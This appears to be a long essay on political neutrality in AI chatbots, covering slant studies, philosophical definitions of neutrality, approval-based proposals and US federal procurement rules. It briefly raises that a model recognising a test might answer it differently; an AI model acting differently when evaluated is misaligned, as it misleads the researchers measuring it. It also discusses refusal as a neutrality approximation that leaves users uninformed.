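In *Templated or fully synthetic?*, Chalkidis (2026) compared three kinds of prompt on the same topics: real prompts from chat logs, templates with a topic inserted, and model-written imitations of real users' prompts. Three people ranked them by how likely a user would be to type them. They put the real prompts first 39% of the time, the imitations 36% and the templates 25%. Answers to the templates and the imitations gave different estimates of the same model's political position. The difference was clearest for supposedly neutral prompts, where the templates exaggerated the model's leaning in the direction of the words inserted into them.

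Models distinguished templates from the other prompts more sharply than people did. A model that can recognise a test might also answer it differently, though Chalkidis didn't show that this happens.

Researchers at Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) used people's own ChatGPT accounts, because neither kind of constructed prompt reproduces a regular user's history with a chatbot. For *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), they recruited 160 ChatGPT users in five states with competitive Senate races, in the last days before the November 2026 midterm elections. A browser extension put the same questions to each person's ChatGPT four times, twice with its memory of earlier conversations on and twice with it off. One question was how the tariffs had affected the country. Another was who to vote for, preceded by a statement that the user cared most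 about the cost of living.

Two models, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, rated each answer from −3 for favouring the Democrats to +3 for favouring the Republicans. With memory on, the answers moved towards the user's own party by 0.10 standard deviations. This effect is small, since the researchers equated another difference they found, of 0.12 standard deviations, to roughly a tenth of a point on the seven-point scale. ChatGPT recommended a candidate in only two of 576 answers when asked for voting advice. The researchers found no substantial differences in its tone or sources, and concluded that the slant seemed to come from what the answers emphasised.

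That conclusion was reached partly by elimination, and the analysis is preliminary, but it would explain the small numbers. A user would notice if ChatGPT told her to vote Republican, but she is much less likely to notice that an answer about tariffs has one more sentence about factories and one fewer about prices, particularly if she usually asks about factories. She also can't compare it with the answer her neighbour got. If the effect lasts, two people who each think they have looked up the facts could disagree slightly about which facts are important.

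### Models as judges and people as judges

There were too many essays for people to read (148,000), so all these studies used models to assess at least some of the text. A model that leans to one side may rate a balanced text as slanted towards the other. Amayuelas and colleagues encountered a version of this problem in a second test, which measured whether a model helped equally with requests to argue for and against the same position. Their main judge model rated 14.5% of the pairs uneven, especially on gender, immigration and climate change. When three judge models from different developers graded the same pairs, the proportion rated even ranged from 85.9% to 97.2%. The judges agreed on which topics were most uneven and on the direction of the imbalance.

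This suggests that comparisons are more trustworthy than totals. If a judge rates every text half a point too far to the right, subtracting one rating from another removes the error. The Princeton researchers could use this because their judges didn't know which answers ChatGPT had personalised. A narrow question also leaves a judge less room to bring in its own views. Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan asked theirs whether an answer made a particular argument, and it agreed with two human annotators slightly better than the annotators agreed with each other. Deciding which side of a topic counts as left-wing is harder to separate from politics. Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan used Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o for this, although they were also testing both models, but kept only the labels on which the two agreed and checked these by hand. The researchers in the Swedish study had not yet finished comparing the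 ratings with those of human coders.

In 2025, Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall had users, rather than models, judge how slanted answers seemed. This is the right way to find out whether people regard a chatbot as biased, which affects whether they trust it, but it is less suited to finding out whether an answer influences them. In a 2018 experiment that Holmes and colleagues discuss, readers rated sentences like "Girls are just as good as boys at math" as fairly egalitarian, yet those sentences made them more likely to think that boys had more natural talent. Users could likewise approve an answer whose framing had already affected them. They could also object to one only because it disagreed with them.

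### Slant and intention

An answer can be slanted without anyone intending it, and several of these findings are hard to attribute to a deliberate plan. Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan's eight models came from competing American and Chinese companies, but their answers slanted in the same direction. It seems more likely that the models were trained on similar text, or went through similar post-training, than that each company separately decided to give libertarian arguments more space. There is also no sign that anyone at OpenAI chose to give Republicans in Ohio a slightly more Republican account of the tariffs. OpenAI built ChatGPT's memory to tailor answers to the user, and the political slant may have been a side effect.

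Grok is the model most likely to have a slant that somebody wanted. Moa Johansson, who co-wrote the Swedish study, said in the Chalmers announcement that Elon Musk, whose company develops Grok, has said he wants it to be more in line with his own political views, and that these values are more visible in its texts. If that explains the difference, a human intention shaped what Grok writes about gender law, but it isn't a communicative intention, because an essay can persuade a reader without her recognising what Musk wanted. If she did recognise it, she might discount the essay, as some people in Holmes and colleagues' first experiment seem to have discounted the sentence about girls and boys.

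A model could also use emphasis to get a message across, as the writer of the reference letter did. To find out, researchers would have to check whether its emphasis depends on what it expects the reader to notice. Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan gave their models the same neutral instructions throughout and no particular reader to write for. If an answer gives one side 90 words and the other 30, researchers can't tell by counting words whether the model is hinting at an opinion or learned from text that covered one side at greater length.

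## The debate over whether an informative answer can be neutral, 2022–2026

Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan used as a baseline an imaginary model that treated every argument on their list alike. Even this model, which followed an impartial rule, leaned slightly libertarian and left-wing. Whether that makes it neutral depends on what neutrality requires, which political philosophers had debated for decades, mostly with governments in mind.

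### Aim, procedure and effect

An answer is neutral in aim if whoever produced it was not trying to favour a side, neutral in procedure if it treats the sides by the same rule, and neutral in effect if it does not help one side more than the other. The political theorist Alan Patten, in *Liberal Neutrality* (2012), draws much the same distinctions for governments and shows that a policy can be neutral in one sense but not in another. Suppose a council opens a field to any team that signs up, in a town where many people want to play softball and only a handful want to play cricket. The rule is the same for everyone, but the softball players gain far more because there are too few cricketers for a game. Or suppose a government has no opinion about whether the majority's religion is true, but gives it official status solely to strengthen its own authority. The government isn't trying to promote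 that religion over the others, yet most people would say the policy is not neutral.

Neutrality of procedure is the easiest kind to test in chatbots. Amayuelas and colleagues tested models with paired requests for and against the same position, using a method from Anthropic in which a judge model rates how far each response complies with the request and how much it hedges. The difference between the two responses' ratings shows whether the model was more reluctant to argue for one side. For example, a model that writes a confident essay for a carbon tax but fills the essay against it with caveats has not applied the same rule to both. A model that passes this test may still help one side more, for instance if most readers already know the other side's arguments.

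Neutrality of effect is hard to achieve and may not be desirable. In *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, Stray (2025) imagines training a model until conversations with it leave people's voting intentions unchanged. Whenever a fact or a good argument would have changed a user's mind, this model would have to hide it, argue against it or lie. Stray also discusses an experiment from early 2024 in which talking to a chatbot about politics made people of all political orientations more likely to say they would vote for Biden, by at most about two percentage points. Stray doesn't treat the shift as proof of bias, because it could have come from good arguments or from misleading omissions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy*, defenders of a neutral state generally mention neutrality of effect only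 to set it aside.

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz took neutrality of effect more seriously. *The Impossibility of Political Neutrality* (Iwasa, 2010) sets out the definition from Raz's 1986 book *The Morality of Freedom*. A person is neutral in the main sense only if she can affect the fortunes of both parties, helps or hinders them equally, and does so *because* the effect is equal. Raz called this principled neutrality. If she affects them equally for some other reason, she has only by-product neutrality.

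Raz used two examples to show how awkward this ideal is. In one, borrowed from Alan Montefiore, two children ask their father to take sides in a quarrel. The older and stronger child will win whether the father stays out of it or helps them equally. Raz concluded that acting neutrally can be unfair. In the other, Somalia and Ethiopia are at war, and Uruguay, which trades with neither, could supply something useful to both that only one of them lacks. Sending it would help that country, but if failing to help counts as hindering, withholding it isn't neutral either. Whether Uruguay's choice is neutral depends on the baseline, and Raz thought there were always several baselines and no rational grounds for choosing between them.

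The same difficulty arises when a chatbot omits a little-known argument. The omission changes nothing relative to what the reader believed beforehand, but it hurts the side whose argument is missing relative to what she would have believed after a full account.

### The argument from selection

The case against neutral answers doesn't need all of Raz's philosophy. It can start from the ordinary work of writing:

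1. An informative answer must select some points, put them in an order and choose words for them.
2. Selecting requires a standard of what matters, even if nobody has stated it.
3. Every such standard favours some view.
4. Therefore, every informative answer favours some view.

Stray defends something close to the second premise when rejecting the advice to "just present the facts". The advice doesn't help until someone decides which facts are most important and how to interpret them. A biased writer rarely needs to lie, because she can omit key facts or pick unrepresentative examples.

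The argument looks weakest when a user asks for the capital of Spain. "Madrid" is a complete answer, the question makes clear what information is relevant, and a Catalan separatist and a Spanish nationalist can both accept it. The answer may favour the view that Spain is a country, but only in a harmless sense. Answers to similar questions can be far from harmless, however. Stray cites research by Emillie de Keulenaar, who found that language models' answers about which country Nagorno-Karabakh belongs to depended on whether people asked in Armenian or Azerbaijani. The third premise is therefore more plausible when the parties to a dispute don't already accept the same standard.

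Reasonable standards of importance can favour different points in the debate over whether to raise the minimum wage. Suppose a model has 100 words to summarise the debate. It may well begin with higher pay if it ranks points by how many low-paid workers they affect, but it may begin with workers who lose their jobs if it ranks points by how badly someone could be hurt. Someone could adopt either standard without caring who wins the debate, but the two summaries could easily leave a reader with different impressions. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a survey in which a participant who had read an answer about the minimum wage wrote, "I didn't think of it that way before. It can hurt people as well."

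The minimum-wage case supports the conclusion only if "favours" refers to effects. The model can apply the same standard to both sides without trying to help either. The argument also does not show that the favoured view is always on the same side of politics. A rule of putting serious harms first might help opponents of a higher minimum wage in one case and opponents of weaker safety laws in another. The consistent slants that researchers have measured need further explanation, such as what the models learned from.

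A request for voting advice is harder still to answer neutrally. If a user asks who to vote for and the model names a candidate, it directly favours that candidate. If the user says she cares most about the cost of living, she supplies part of the standard for comparing the candidates, and the model could set out what each one proposes to do about prices. It would still have to decide whether to include the candidates' records as well as their promises, and which forecasts to believe. These difficulties don't arise if she only wants to know where to vote.

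Users often set part of the standard implicitly, through the purpose of their conversation. *In conversation with Artificial Intelligence* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2022) argues that Grice's maxims are a good guide for chatbots but mean different things in different kinds of conversation. Scientific discussion aims at knowledge, so accuracy and evidence matter most. Democratic discussion has to let people who disagree cooperate, so it requires civility and respect for everyone's equal standing. In creative writing, truth may hardly matter, and political satire may be deliberately uncivil. An economist who asks about the minimum wage might therefore want estimates of job losses, while a voter might also want to hear what each side considers fair.

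Knowing the purpose narrows the choice of standard without making it neutral. Even in science, as Kasirzadeh and Gabriel point out, someone has to decide how much evidence is enough. If regulators demand a lot of evidence before they call a chemical toxic, they will rarely condemn a safe one, which benefits producers, but they will approve more toxic ones, which harms consumers. Demanding less evidence reverses these risks. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel conclude that chatbots should be able to state such value judgements when necessary.

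Some recent tests of chatbots also apply different standards to different requests. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) counts writing a one-sided essay on request as neutral, but not refusing to write it. Questions about what someone *should* do require a balanced answer, and questions with a false premise require a correction that doesn't overcorrect. *NewsBench* (2026), a test of how models report the news, has very similar rules. Its graders also look for subtler signs of a political lean, such as omissions and demands for more proof from one side. The highest rating in both tests is "approximate neutrality".

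### What depends on intent

None of the premises of the argument from selection mentions an intention, so the argument applies whether or not a model has intentions. A model that has intentions much like a person's and sincerely tries to summarise the minimum-wage debate fairly still has to put one point first, and its summary may still help one side more, as the council's rule helped the softball players. A model with no intentions also puts one point first, because its training made that order more probable. The argument requires a standard only in the sense of a pattern that determines what goes in, and that pattern can come from training data.

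A model without intentions can't have principled neutrality in Raz's sense, because it doesn't act for reasons. It could have at most by-product neutrality, though its developers could train it with equal effects in mind. It also passes the test of aim too easily, because it can favour one side without trying to, just as a loaded die favours one number.

*Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) cites research which found that people consider algorithmic decisions less driven by bad intentions or self-interest than human ones, and so more neutral. People may see language models the same way. But a model with no motives can still give slanted answers, because it can learn a slant from text whose writers had motives of their own.

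Intent affects whether a model can be sincere. A chatbot that says it tried to be fair can be sincere only if it did try. If it has no intentions, it can at most describe its answer correctly.

Whether a model has communicative intent also affects how we should describe a misleading omission. A model that left out job losses to get a reader to support a higher minimum wage would be manipulating her. If it left them out because its training text rarely mentioned them, she would be just as badly informed, but the model would not have manipulated her. A company might have, if it had noticed the pattern and kept it because it liked the results.

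We might blame a model for manipulation if we thought it could answer for its actions. For an unintended slant, the obvious candidates for blame are the developers, particularly if they knew about it and did nothing.

A model with communicative intent could also give each side 50 words and still let the reader see which side it preferred, for example by saying nothing good about the other side except that its supporters are sincere. This would be an implicature, like the one in Grice's reference letter. A model without communicative intent might produce the same sentence, and many readers would infer the same opinion, but the model wouldn't hold one.

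Two identical summaries have the same literal content, order and omissions whether or not either model intended anything. A voter worried about being misinformed therefore has reason to check all three, even if philosophers still disagree about the model's mind.

### Approximations and their costs

In *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), a group of computer scientists and political scientists, argued that no AI system could be fully neutral. US procurement rules were then about to make neutrality a practical requirement. The paper gives several theoretical reasons. The ideal of neutrality itself rests on values such as tolerance and civility. Moderate opinions are also political, even though they lie between left and right. Saying nothing tends to help whichever side is already stronger.

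Patten's account contains a good reply to the first of these. Someone can have non-neutral reasons for being neutral. The United States might stay neutral in a dispute between Denmark and Norway because it wants to keep its friendship with Sweden, and its neutrality between them would still be real. Similarly, a developer who values tolerance can apply the same rule to both sides of the minimum-wage debate, but can't claim to be neutral about tolerance.

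Iwasa uses arithmetic to illustrate the problem with moderate opinions. Suppose one citizen wants −4 units of some good and another wants 6. A government that supplies 1 unit is equally far from both. If a third citizen wants exactly 1, that amount favours her, and no amount is equally far from all three. The government could come close by supplying 1,000 units, which is 1,004, 994 and 999 units away from what they want, but then nobody would be happy. An answer has an advantage over a government here because it isn't limited to a single number. It can describe all three positions, though there is still a choice about how much to say about each.

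Fisher and colleagues also give technical reasons. The people who write the training data and rate a model's responses have political views. The model's choice of words is also partly random, so even a model that is neutral on average may sometimes give a slanted answer. Fisher and colleagues add that nobody can fully predict the consequences of an action or be certain of the intention behind it, which makes neutrality of effect and aim hard to verify. This objection applies less to neutrality of procedure, since researchers can check whether a model treats paired requests alike.

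Fisher and colleagues nevertheless think getting closer to neutrality is worthwhile, and they quote Raz's remark that it "can be a matter of degree". Iwasa takes Raz to argue in the same book that neutrality can't even be approximated. The two readings may be compatible. Once someone has chosen a baseline, an action can be closer to or further from equal treatment. But if there is no reason to prefer one baseline to another, developers have no single ideal to approach.

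Fisher and colleagues propose eight approximations of neutrality. Four concern a single answer, three concern the behaviour of a whole system, and one concerns all the systems that people use. The table applies them to the question "Should the government raise the minimum wage?"

| Level | Approximation | What the user would get | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | Refusal | A statement that the model won't discuss it | She learns nothing about the issue |
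| Answer | Avoidance | The current minimum wage and nothing more | She may be confused, or take the figure as an endorsement |
| Answer | Reasonable pluralism | Every reasonable view | Someone has to decide what is reasonable, and the answer may be very long |
| Answer | Output transparency | An argument for one side, labelled as biased | A label doesn't stop the argument from influencing her |
| System | Uniform neutrality | The same answer as everyone else | The answer ignores her circumstances and may itself be slanted |
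| System | Reflective neutrality | An answer that matches her own leanings | She meets fewer opposing views |
| System | System transparency | An account of the model's general leanings | A slant can influence people who know about it |
| Ecosystem | Neutrality through diversity | A choice of models with different leanings | She may get contradictory answers, and some models may spread misinformation |

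Avoidance is the counterpart of Iwasa's 1,000 units. Fisher and colleagues define it as keeping the answer more than a certain distance from the one the user would prefer, so it treats the sides alike by disappointing both. Refusal does the same if the model refuses consistently. A model that declines to argue for a higher minimum wage but will argue against one is biased overall, even though each refusal may look cautious.

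Uniform and reflective neutrality pull in opposite directions. If K and L stand for information about two different users, uniform neutrality requires that

M(x | K) ≈ M(x | L)

so the model M should answer the question x in roughly the same way for both. Reflective neutrality requires a different answer whenever the users' politics differ. It is hard to see how both could approximate the same ideal. Reflective neutrality does follow one rule, since it agrees with everybody equally, but that is a rule for treating users rather than for treating the sides of a debate. ChatGPT's slight shift towards its users' own parties before the 2026 midterms was a weak version of it, although nobody seems to have planned it as a form of neutrality.

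The formal definition of neutrality through diversity is also too permissive, because it requires only that the available models' answers vary by more than some threshold. Ten models could meet it by ranging from mild to enthusiastic support for a higher minimum wage, and a user who tried them all would never see an argument against it. People would need models that disagree in the same directions as the public, and they would need to know which way each model leans. To help with this, Fisher and colleagues suggest a "political nutrition label" that would list a system's biases by type and explain where they might come from.

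### Maximum equal approval

Reasonable pluralism is the most informative of the approximations for the minimum-wage question, but it does not settle which of many balanced answers to give. Stray's proposal, which the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, published in February 2025, is to let the two sides decide. Researchers would survey people on each side of an issue and ask whether an answer fairly includes their view, given that it may also include others. The best answer has the highest approval that both sides can share equally, which Stray calls maximum equal approval.

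More formally, let s₁ and s₂ be the approval scores that the two groups give an answer. Researchers first discard any answer if another one does better with one group and at least as well with the other. The answers that survive make up what economists call the Pareto frontier, P. From these, they choose the answer y* with the smallest gap between the groups:

y* = the y in P that minimises |s₁(y) − s₂(y)|

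Stray and colleagues tested the idea with 7,434 Americans and 20 contested policy issues, including the minimum wage. They took real questions from Reddit and had five models answer them with minimal instructions. They also had one of the models, GPT-5.4, write an answer for each side and a balanced one, with a short paragraph for each side and a sentence acknowledging reasonable disagreement. Each participant rated one answer on each of four issues, without knowing which model had written it. A score of 0.5 on their scale is the midpoint between agreeing and disagreeing with "I approve of this AI response", and 0.75 means "agree". GPT's three specially written answers had these average scores:

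| Answer | Conservative side | Liberal side | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argues the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0.26 |
| Argues the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0.28 |
| Gives both sides | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.01 |

Suppose these were the scores for a single question. All three answers would be on the frontier because none scores higher than another with both groups. The balanced answer would win because it has the smallest gap. A refusal that scored 0.40 with both groups would have no gap, but researchers would already have discarded it because both groups prefer the balanced answer. The rule therefore favors answers that are useful as well as even.

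When Stray and colleagues compared all eight answers, the balanced one was best on 60% of the issues, and no other answer was best on more than 15%. On average, people scored it less than 10% below an answer that took their side. GPT's ordinary answers scored 0.72 with liberals and 0.60 with conservatives. Some issues differed sharply from the average. Including both sides lowered conservatives' approval by 26% on abortion and liberals' approval by 14% on moving money from the police to social services.

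The proposal keeps the second premise of the argument from selection and supplies a standard under which a point matters if including it makes people feel fairly represented. The third premise still applies because, as Stray openly says, the standard rests on the democratic value of treating people who disagree with equal respect. This is another case of being neutral for non-neutral reasons.

The proposal doesn't guarantee that an answer will have a neutral effect on opinions. Both sides could approve of an answer that then persuades many of its readers. Stray welcomes that outcome if the arguments were good, but approval can't show that they were. Earlier research on framing found that people can be influenced by a sentence they consider fair, so an answer could pass the survey with a slant that neither side noticed.

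### False balance and the choice of sides

False balance means presenting the sides of a question as more evenly matched than the evidence supports. Journalists often do this while trying to be fair. A rule that rewards balance could have the same result, and survey participants accused the balanced answers of "false both-sides-ism" more often than the others.

Not every such accusation is justified. One participant rejected a balanced answer about school vouchers, saying "There are not two sides of this coin". Support for vouchers depends partly on how much one values parents' choices and common schools, so this looks more like disagreement with the other side than a complaint about evidence. The objection is stronger when the dispute is about facts. If 40% of a population rejects a well-established finding, they will probably approve of an answer that treats it as an open question and disapprove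 of one that doesn't. The answer with the highest equal approval might then have to be vague about something known.

Stray and colleagues deal with this partly by limiting the study to questions of policy, such as whether people favour carbon taxes, rather than whether the climate is changing. They also expect maximum equal approval to make models more factual, because raters will object to misleading arguments from the other side. That could work for errors that raters can recognise, but is less likely to work for errors that a whole side believes. Stray and colleagues leave this question to future research.

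In the 2025 proposal, Stray considers what a chatbot should do when someone asks about the shape of the earth. Hedging every time would be tiresome, so most users should just hear that the earth is round. A user who believes the earth is flat should also get the best arguments for that view, in the hope that the arguments against it will prove more convincing. If an important policy ever depended on the question, perhaps everyone should see both sets of arguments. This treats the flat-earther humanely, but it makes what counts as a side depend on who is asking and gives up uniform neutrality on a question with a settled answer.

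Values, like facts, can seem settled. In 2025, Fisher and colleagues tested several models, now long out of date, with questions based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. They wanted direct answers, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet offered a range of views 68.8% of the time. Evidence can't settle whether this was a mistake in the way it can settle the shape of the earth. Anyone who thinks a chatbot should simply endorse the right to a fair trial has decided that neutrality doesn't apply to some values. Patten makes this decision explicitly for governments, arguing that a state that is neutral because it values self-determination has no reason to be neutral towards people who want to deny it to others.

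Someone also has to decide which groups to survey. Stray and colleagues suggest that a position deserves to be included when enough people hold it, however plausible it is. One method they mention sorts a population of n people into k positions and guarantees representation to any sufficiently like-minded group of at least n/k. Stray thinks it may be practical to consider only three to five groups. With five groups, the guarantee starts at

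n / 5 = 20% of the population

so a view that 15% of people hold could be left out. This weakens Stray's claim that the approach favours minorities. Once a small group counts as a side, its approval matters as much as a large group's, but it has to be large enough to count. The result also depends on which population one starts from. A survey about Nagorno-Karabakh would find different sides in Armenia, in Azerbaijan and in the world as a whole.

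Another objection is that treating unequal parties equally can preserve the stronger one's advantage, as in the case of the father and his children. Stray and colleagues reply that people often disagree about which side has more power, and that openly favouring one side would drive the other away from a shared source of information. They acknowledge that equal approval may not always be the right measure. Their reply would not satisfy the weaker child, but it is persuasive for a chatbot with users on all sides, because its main value may be that they all trust it.

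### Wikipedia's neutral point of view

Stray presents maximum equal approval as a mathematical version of a policy that already works, Wikipedia's "neutral point of view". The test under that policy is whether editors can write an article so that "all the major participants" in a dispute agree it presents their views accurately. As in Stray's proposal, the participants can still disagree with each other as long as they agree that the text treats them fairly.

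Wikipedia's editors are supposed to give each view space in proportion to its prominence in reliable sources, not the number of people who hold it. A flat-earth movement could gain millions of members and still not get a paragraph in the article on the earth, as long as reliable sources continued to dismiss it. This protects against false balance better than a survey does, because people who reject a settled fact can't make it seem disputed through their numbers alone. But people then argue over which sources are reliable. Elon Musk, for example, has complained that Wikipedia is an extension of "legacy media propaganda" because it accepts such media as valid sources.

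In October 2025, Musk's company xAI launched Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by its model Grok, as a more neutral alternative to Wikipedia. In *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia*, Vlahos, Bied and De Bie (2026) compared the two encyclopedias' articles on 1,394 politicians who had served in governments around the world. They gave four models a definition of neutrality adapted from Wikipedia's policy and asked them to rate every article. On average, the models rated 39% of Grokipedia's articles and 29.7% of Wikipedia's as biased. Grokipedia was more favorable to politicians from economically right-wing parties, and Wikipedia to those from parties that supported equality for gay and transgender people. Grok itself rated Grokipedia as slightly more biased than Wikipedia.

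To check whether using Wikipedia's definition gave Wikipedia an unfair advantage, Vlahos and colleagues repeated the test without it on 100 pairs of articles, and 86% of the ratings stayed the same. A more serious problem is how differently the models applied the definition. Given the same articles and the same definition, Claude considered only 25% of the articles neutral, whereas DeepSeek considered 86.9% neutral. Even people who agree to adopt Wikipedia's policy can therefore expect to disagree about whether a text follows it.

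People who disagree about whether a Wikipedia article is neutral can argue about it in public. Anyone who finds an article unfair can propose a change, and people on the other side of the dispute can object. Articles tend to be more neutral when many editors with opposing views have worked on them than when the editors were few or like-minded. A chatbot writes a separate answer for each user, and normally nobody from the other side of the dispute reads it.

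## Neutrality as a requirement on AI developers, 2024–2026

In February 2024, users found that Google's chatbot Gemini changed the race or sex of Vikings, popes and America's founding fathers when asked for pictures of them. Google soon stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people. Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president, explained that the company had tuned Gemini to show a range of people, since someone who asks for a picture of a football team probably doesn't want every player to look alike. The tuning had failed to account for requests where a range made no sense.

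Google had chosen variety on purpose but had not intended the inaccurate depictions of Vikings. The difference between intended and unintended results became important when the US government began to write rules about political bias in AI.

### The executive order

President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, on July 23, 2025. Without naming Gemini, the order attributes the historical images to a model trained to put diversity, equity and inclusion ahead of accuracy. It covers only the language models that federal agencies buy. Trump wrote that the government should be "hesitant to regulate" models in the private market.

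Under the order, agencies may buy only models developed in accordance with two "Unbiased AI Principles":

- **Truth-seeking.** Models must answer requests for facts or analysis truthfully. They must prioritise historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.
- **Ideological neutrality.** Models must be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that don't manipulate responses in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI". Developers must not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" in a model's outputs, unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily find out about them.

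The exception for prompted judgments lets a model write a one-sided essay for a user who asks for one. The broader exception for accessible judgments lets a developer build in a political judgment if it discloses this, for example by publishing the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message). A model with a disclosed slant might therefore comply even though it would not be neutral in aim, procedure or effect.

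The order also decides some contested questions in advance. Its description of DEI includes the "incorporation of concepts" such as unconscious bias and systemic racism. A user who asks why two groups earn different wages may well want to know what researchers have found about both. An answer that leaves them out to avoid favouring DEI is not neutral, but by the order's account, neither is an answer that relies on them.

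### Slant that nobody intended

The ban on intentional encoding doesn't cover most of the slants that independent researchers have measured. If a model gives libertarian arguments more space because of its training text, its developer hasn't intentionally encoded that slant.

However, the requirement that models be neutral tools does not mention intention. If it is separate from the sentence about developers, an unintended slant could breach it, though "manipulate" usually implies intent. If the sentence about developers explains how to meet the requirement, an unintended slant is allowed. The truth-seeking principle would rule out a slant that makes an answer false, but an answer can emphasize some points far more than others without containing a false statement.

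A harder case is a developer that discovers a slant and leaves it in place because removing it would be expensive. The developer has knowingly sold a slanted model, but by Ward and colleagues' definition it does not intend the slant, just as Bob did not intend to destroy Alice's car when he burned down his garage.

A rule based only on intention could also discourage companies from looking for political slants in their models. A company that has never measured its model's politics can honestly say it didn't know. Once it measures them, it must either explain why it did nothing or retrain the model, and retraining involves deliberate decisions about political content. Someone who disliked the result could call those decisions ideological, even if the company only wanted to treat both sides alike.

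### Turning the principles into contracts

The Office of Management and Budget, which oversees how federal agencies carry out the president's policies, issued its guidance on December 11, 2025 as memo M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025). The memo gave agencies until March 11, 2026 to update their purchasing policies. It repeated the two principles but dropped the words "such as DEI". It will expire after two years unless the office extends it.

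Vought's guidance requires agencies to obtain four things from a vendor: an acceptable use policy, a summary of the model and its known risks, guidance for users, and a way for users to report outputs that violate the principles. It does not set a score that a model has to reach. For more sensitive uses, agencies can also request the system prompt, which is fairly good evidence of what the developer intended, and the results of bias tests, such as tests with pairs of political prompts. Because bias tests measure what a model does regardless of intent, agencies can use them to find unintended slants, but the guidance does not make clear whether those slants are violations.

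The Department of Energy went further in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), a letter to its contracting officers. The letter includes a clause under which an AI system must not "systematically favor or disfavor any political party, ideology, or viewpoint" by default, a rule that also covers unintended slant. Contractors must test for bias, correct at their own expense any material bias the government finds, and check every year that the system still complies. If they don't fix a problem in time, the department can withhold payment.

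The word "viewpoint" is too broad, because a system that states that vaccines don't cause autism disfavours the viewpoint that they do. The clause also requires accurate answers, so the department presumably doesn't want false balance about vaccines, but the clause doesn't specify whether accuracy or neutrality takes priority. The letter exempts management and operating contracts, under which outside organisations run the national laboratories, because applying the policy to research was too complicated.

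The most influential version came from the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that many other agencies use. GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), a draft published in March, kept the ban on intentional encoding but left out both exceptions. It also restored DEI as the example of a dogma. The draft would let GSA test a model at any time for "unsolicited ideological content", using benchmarks it didn't have to disclose. If GSA ended a contract because a model broke the principles, the contractor would have to pay the reasonable costs of shutting the system down.

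GSA published a second draft in June. Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the drafts, found that only the neutrality rules had become stricter. Contractors would now have to ensure that a model followed the principles, whereas the first draft had required only "commercial efforts" to do so. The second draft listed ways ideological content might enter a model, including the selection of training data, fine-tuning and system prompts. GSA would now have to reveal its benchmarks, but only if it cited bias as grounds for action against a contractor.

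Four civil liberties groups, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), the Center for Democracy & Technology, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) and Upturn, urged GSA to remove the principles. EPIC (2026) summarised their comments as saying that the requirements were technically infeasible, poorly defined and open to political misuse. The draft did not explain how a developer should implement or measure "objectivity" or "historical accuracy", so the government would have wide discretion to decide that a model had failed. Developers might then adjust their models to suit whichever administration was in office. BSA, a software industry group, also said the principles were infeasible to implement, and the trade group ACT (2026) warned that GSA could end contracts arbitrarily.

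The objection about discretion is stronger than the one about feasibility. Developers can measure and reduce particular slants, as several already do, even though they can't make a model perfectly neutral. But they can't prepare for a secret test of an undefined quality. A published test might also have flaws, but contractors and the public could argue about them.

GSA conceded most of these points. It announced the final clause on September 28, 2026, for immediate use, and the clause took effect on October 19. Will (2026) reported in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that GSA had removed the ban on embedding partisan or ideological judgments. Contractors must instead use "reasonable efforts" to make a model prioritise "accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity" and acknowledge uncertainty.

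| Version | What it requires on ideology | How firmly |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order, July 2025 | No dogmas "such as DEI", and no intentionally encoded judgments unless users prompt them or can readily see them | Agencies may buy only models developed this way |
| GSA's first draft, March 2026 | The same, without the exceptions | "Commercial efforts" |
| Department of Energy, May 2026 | No systematic favouring of any party, ideology or viewpoint by default | Contractors must ensure it |
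| GSA's second draft, June 2026 | No manipulation in favour of "ideological dogma" | Contractors must ensure it |
| GSA's final clause, September 2026 | No separate rule, only accuracy and objectivity | "Reasonable efforts" |

GSA kept its right to assess models for bias and "unsolicited ideological content", and can now suspend a model at any time. Contractors must also report, within seven days, any material change that materially increases a model's bias. Neither provision depends on the developer's intent. GSA reduced the cost of a failed contract to contractors by capping liability for shutting a system down at 25% of the order.

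Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, greeted the removal of the principles with "Hallelujah" (Will 2026, *‘Hallelujah’*). She thought the changes reflected how unworkable the requirement was, technically and contractually. Corynne McSherry, EFF's legal director, said it was hard to criticise tests for bias but that she didn't know exactly what "unsolicited ideological content" meant. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought an official could still use the remaining wording to pressure a vendor, though with less room than before.

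The executive order remains in force, so any models agencies buy must still follow the two principles. GSA's clause no longer lists the "unbiased AI principles", but contractors must still provide documents and testing methods tied to them on request. The clause is provisional, because GSA issued it as a deviation from its regulations. In its alert *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, the law firm Wiley says it expects formal rulemaking to follow.

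### What developers ask of their models

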